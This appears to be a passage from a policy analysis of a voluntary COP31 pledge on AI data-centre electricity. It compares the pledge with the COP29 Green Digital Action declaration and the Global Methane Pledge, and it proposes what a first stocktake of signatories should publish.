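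The total can also improve without any signatory changing its practices. If a company that uses 400 GWh of hydropower a year had joined the other four in 2026, their combined clean share would have risen from 50% to 64% on the day it signed. Since the pledge stays open to new signatories until COP32, anyone comparing two years would have to use the same group for both.

Collective results also weaken incentives. A company that accounts for 1% of the group's electricity can abandon its plans with little effect on the total, so it can leave the effort to others. If many companies do this, the group will fail without any one member appearing to be at fault.

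### The case for a soft pledge

Defenders of the pledge can reply that a strict text might have achieved less because fewer would have signed it. This can be true. If a strict pledge covered 10% of the world's data-centre electricity and its signatories cut their use of unclean power by 30%, data centres' total use of unclean power would fall by about 3%, assuming the signatories' power mix is typical. A soft pledge that covered 80% and led to a cut of only 5% would reduce the total by 4%.

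However, this argument depends on wide coverage. Without the American and Chinese governments, the countries that signed account for at most about 30% of data-centre electricity, so the same 5% cut would come to at most 1.5% of the total. Alibaba and other companies add something to this, but the pledge has soft terms and so far still lacks wide coverage. Soft terms also do not seem to have been the main attraction for governments in Antalya, since far more of them backed the summit's numerical electrification target.

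A looser text also gives specialists time to settle their methods. That is a reason to postpone targets for energy per prompt, but not targets for metered electricity use.

Concern for reputation might help enforce the pledge. Once a company has signed, its shareholders, customers and staff can cite the pledge against it. But they can only do this if they know what the company has done, and experience with methane suggests that identifying individual emitters helps. According to S&P Global's *Global response rate to UNEP methane alerts rises to 12%* (2025), UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts about particular leaks by October 2025, and although most still went unanswered, the response rate had risen sharply in a year.

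Finally, a non-binding pledge can make it easier to introduce binding laws later. A ministry that has endorsed clean power for data centres can cite the endorsement when arguing for a rule at home, and officials who compile a first voluntary inventory will know how to run a compulsory one. Annex A is meant to help prepare for such laws. Two earlier pledges can help show whether this happens in practice.

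### The COP29 declaration, two years on

The Declaration on Green Digital Action is the closest precedent, because it also came from a COP Presidency working with ITU and covered the climate impact of digital technology. By the end of COP29 in November 2024, 75 countries and more than 1,170 companies, campaign groups and other organisations had endorsed it, according to ITU's *Countries and organizations step up Green Digital Action after COP29*. That is about eight times as many countries as the Antalya pledge had at its launch.

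The pledge has eight objectives. Besides cutting the industry's own emissions and waste, they include resilient networks, digital skills, better data, sustainable innovation, consumer education and the exchange of good practice. Hardly any government or company would object to these, which probably helps explain the long list of endorsements.

There is little evidence of what happened next. In CoAct Database's *COP29 Declaration on Green Digital Action*, an entry in a catalogue of voluntary climate initiatives, researchers found no targets and gave the declaration 0.00 out of 1 for accountability. According to Chan, Reyes de La Lanza and colleagues in *CoAct Database indices*, the score is an average of seven items: monitoring arrangements, regular reports, requirements for members, an advisory body, quantifiable targets, a published budget and a published governance structure. A score of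 zero means the researchers found none of them.

The declaration did better on "output effectiveness", with 0.40. This is the share of an initiative's functions for which it has produced something relevant, such as a training manual if it offers training. Even a perfect score would not show that emissions had fallen. The database lists five functions for the declaration, so presumably two of them had matching outputs. Chan and colleagues interpret scores in this range as first steps towards implementation.

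These scores are uncertain because the database entry is clearly incomplete, with only 170 participants and one year of activity, 2024. Some follow-up may have taken place under the name of Green Digital Action rather than the declaration. At the time of COP29, ITU said it was working on a public database of technology companies' emissions, which would have been a step towards accountability. ITU doesn't mention such a database in its announcement of the Antalya pledge, although it would be the obvious tool for the stocktakes.

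The Antalya pledge would do slightly better on the same seven tests. It earns a point for monitoring because of the stocktakes, and a generous assessor might give it another for expecting members to select annex commitments. Its score would then be 0.14 or 0.29. A published report at COP32 would raise the score further.

### The Global Methane Pledge

The Global Methane Pledge is older and much more specific than the Antalya pledge. More than 100 countries joined the United States and the European Union in launching it at COP26 in 2021. Signatories agree to take voluntary action to collectively cut global methane emissions by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030, and to improve their national emissions inventories. The 159 countries and the EU that now take part produced 61% of global methane emissions in 2024, according to *Global Methane Pledge*, an assessment by Hoppe and Scheewel (2026)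 for the NewClimate Institute, a German research group. Türkiye is not a member.

The methane pledge has a quantity, a baseline and a deadline, all of which the Antalya text lacks, but it doesn't assign any country a share of the 30%. NewClimate Institute's *Methodological Annex* (2026) has two criteria for judging this: whether an initiative has clear targets with a baseline, and whether anyone can hold individual countries to them. The methane pledge meets only the first, and the Antalya pledge meets neither.

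Methane emissions have risen since 2020. Hoppe and Scheewel compare ten large emitters that signed with ten that did not. Between 2020 and 2024, emissions grew in nine of the signatories and seven of the others. The simple average was growth of about 1.9% a year in each group. To reach the goal, global emissions must fall every year by 3% of their 2020 level. Hoppe and Scheewel found no evidence that signatories do better than non-signatories.

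Oil, gas and coal operations released about 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025, and there is still no sign of a decline, according to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. A UN status report released during COP30 projected that total methane emissions would be 5% higher in 2030. Outlook Business' *Global Methane Progress Significant, Yet Faster Action Needed to Meet 2030 Targets* reported that countries' current plans could instead cut emissions by 8%, which is still far from 30%.

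This does not prove that the pledge had no effect. Its supporters can point to several things:

- The forecast for 2030 has improved. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025) attributes this to national policies, regulation and changes in markets. The improvement is about 14 million tonnes a year, roughly a ninth of what all technically feasible measures could save. Some of it would have happened without any pledge.
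- Several members have passed laws. The IEA names Colombia, the EU and Nigeria as having introduced comprehensive methane regulations to implement their pledges.
- Money has followed. Philanthropists committed more than $480 million to cutting methane and similar pollutants at COP31, according to Xinhua's *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants* (2026), which brought their total since 2021 to over $1 billion.

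Comparing members with non-members may also understate the methane pledge's effect. China never joined, but it adopted a national methane plan in 2023. If pressure from the pledge contributed to that plan, the benefit would appear among the non-members.

Governments can treat the same commitment very differently, as Nigeria and Australia did after joining the Global Methane Pledge. Nigeria joined in 2021 and has since introduced methane regulations. Hoppe and Scheewel think the pledge reinforced Nigeria's ambition, although the country had worked on these pollutants since 2012 and its data are too poor to show what has happened to emissions. Australia joined in 2022, and its government stressed that the pledge was aspirational and non-binding. Australia still has no separate methane target, and official projections show its methane emissions falling by only 1.5% between 2020 and 2030.

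Most members look more like Australia, at least in their written plans. By April 2026, 141 countries had submitted updated climate plans for the period to 2035. All the plans cover methane, but only five include a numerical target for cutting methane from fossil fuel operations, the IEA found.

The methane pledge therefore supports a weaker form of the third premise of WRI's argument. Some governments turned the voluntary promise into law, but most did not, and those that did were mostly already moving in that direction. The methane pledge also suggests that a numerical target for AI would not have been enough to hold signatories to account. Its number and baseline let everyone see that the world is missing the goal, but no particular government has to answer for it. The Antalya pledge has no numerical target, so people may not even be able to tell if it fails.

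### What research on voluntary pledges has found

The two precedents fit a wider pattern. *Ten Years of Paris Agreement* (Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma, 2025) reports that governments and others have launched more than 475 cooperative climate initiatives at COPs. The Paris Agreement has a system for reviewing what countries do, but these initiatives have no equivalent, and many attract attention at their launch without showing steady progress afterwards. In a submission to the UN, the research groups and networks ACHIEVE, BioCAM4 and CAMDA (2025) wrote that the lack of tracking had allowed people to neglect initiatives that were doing badly, particularly those meant to help developing countries adapt to climate change.

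According to the CoAct Database, voluntary initiatives became better until 2018 at producing what they had promised, but have not improved since.

Tachovsky's statement is short, but WRI has studied this subject for years. Its guide to designing such initiatives recommends seven elements: a clear need, a defined purpose, actionable goals, the right participants, solid governance, activities that lead to results, and regular reporting. WRI finds that regular public reporting is still the exception.

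The Antalya pledge clearly meets the first of these, since no earlier COP initiative dealt so directly with AI's footprint. Its purpose is also reasonably clear, although it covers both limiting AI's footprint and spreading AI's use. It has no actionable goals, and most of the big users of electricity for AI have not signed it. The ITU hosts the pledge, but there is no published budget or decision-making body. It is too early to tell how good the reporting will be.

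It would be unfair to expect results from a pledge that is a few weeks old. WRI's *Assessing intergovernmental climate initiatives* allows for this by setting different expectations for initial pledges, emerging efforts and established initiatives. Some voluntary efforts become stronger with age. The SIDS Lighthouses Initiative, which promotes renewable energy on small islands, met its targets for 2020 and 2023 and set a third for 2030. The Powering Past Coal Alliance, which Britain and Canada launched at COP23, has an active secretariat and still reports on its progress.

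Both of these had a more definite aim than the Antalya pledge. It is also hard to tell from the research whether having a secretariat helps an initiative succeed. An initiative with serious backers is more likely to get a secretariat, and also more likely to succeed for other reasons, so adding a secretariat to a weak pledge may not do much.

McPherson and Cecchi's *Can Voluntary Climate Initiatives Deliver Results?* reports that COP Presidencies' initiatives get the most publicity, but many of those led by countries fall outside the UN's reporting requirements, designed mainly for groups that include both governments and civil society. The Antalya pledge has signatories of both kinds, so it may fit those requirements better than most. Türkiye could register it on the UN's Global Climate Action Portal, where initiatives report on their progress. WRI's *Climate High-Level Champions and the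 Marrakech Partnership for Global Climate Action* (2025) recommends that every Presidency do this for the initiatives it launches.

Registration would also help the pledge continue after COP31. Ethiopia will preside over COP32, and its government has no duty to give time or staff to a Turkish initiative. It will probably have its own initiatives to promote.

### What the first stocktake would need to publish

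To judge the pledge, outsiders would need at least a public list of all signatories, with the date each one signed and the annex commitments it selected. A total number of signatures or a selection of success stories would not be enough. Publishing the list would take almost no extra work, because ITU collects endorsements through its own form. Journalists and researchers could then do much of the checking themselves, as NewClimate has done for methane.

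For each signatory, the stocktake should also publish:

- total and clean electricity use in gigawatt-hours, for the last full year before it signed and for every year since, if it runs data centres
- the method behind the clean figure, including whether the signatory matched its purchases by the year or by the hour
- what it has done about each annex commitment, with a link to the law, inventory, course or tender rules in question
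- any money or computing time that it has given to others, and whether it had already promised this elsewhere
- who checked the information, if anyone did

An entry for an invented company might read: "Used 1,200 GWh in 2025 and 1,500 GWh in 2026, of which 600 and 900 GWh were clean, matched annually. Not independently checked." A reader could work out that the clean share had risen from 50% to 60%, and that the company used 600 GWh from other sources in both years.

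Many signatories would have less to report. A university without a data centre could describe its purchasing rules, and a small charity should not have to fill in a long form. But the stocktake should list every signatory that sent nothing. Otherwise signatories with poor results could stay silent, and the published entries would make the group look better than it is.

Signatories whose national law restricts the release of data could name the law and give a range instead of an exact figure.

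The first stocktake, at COP32, will come too early to show much change. Most of the first signatories joined in the autumn of 2026, and COP32 will take place before the end of 2027, so they won't yet have figures for a full calendar year after signing. They can use the stocktake to publish their baselines and agree on a common format. COP33 in 2028 would be the first chance to properly compare results before and after signing, but only if the signatories have recorded their baselines.
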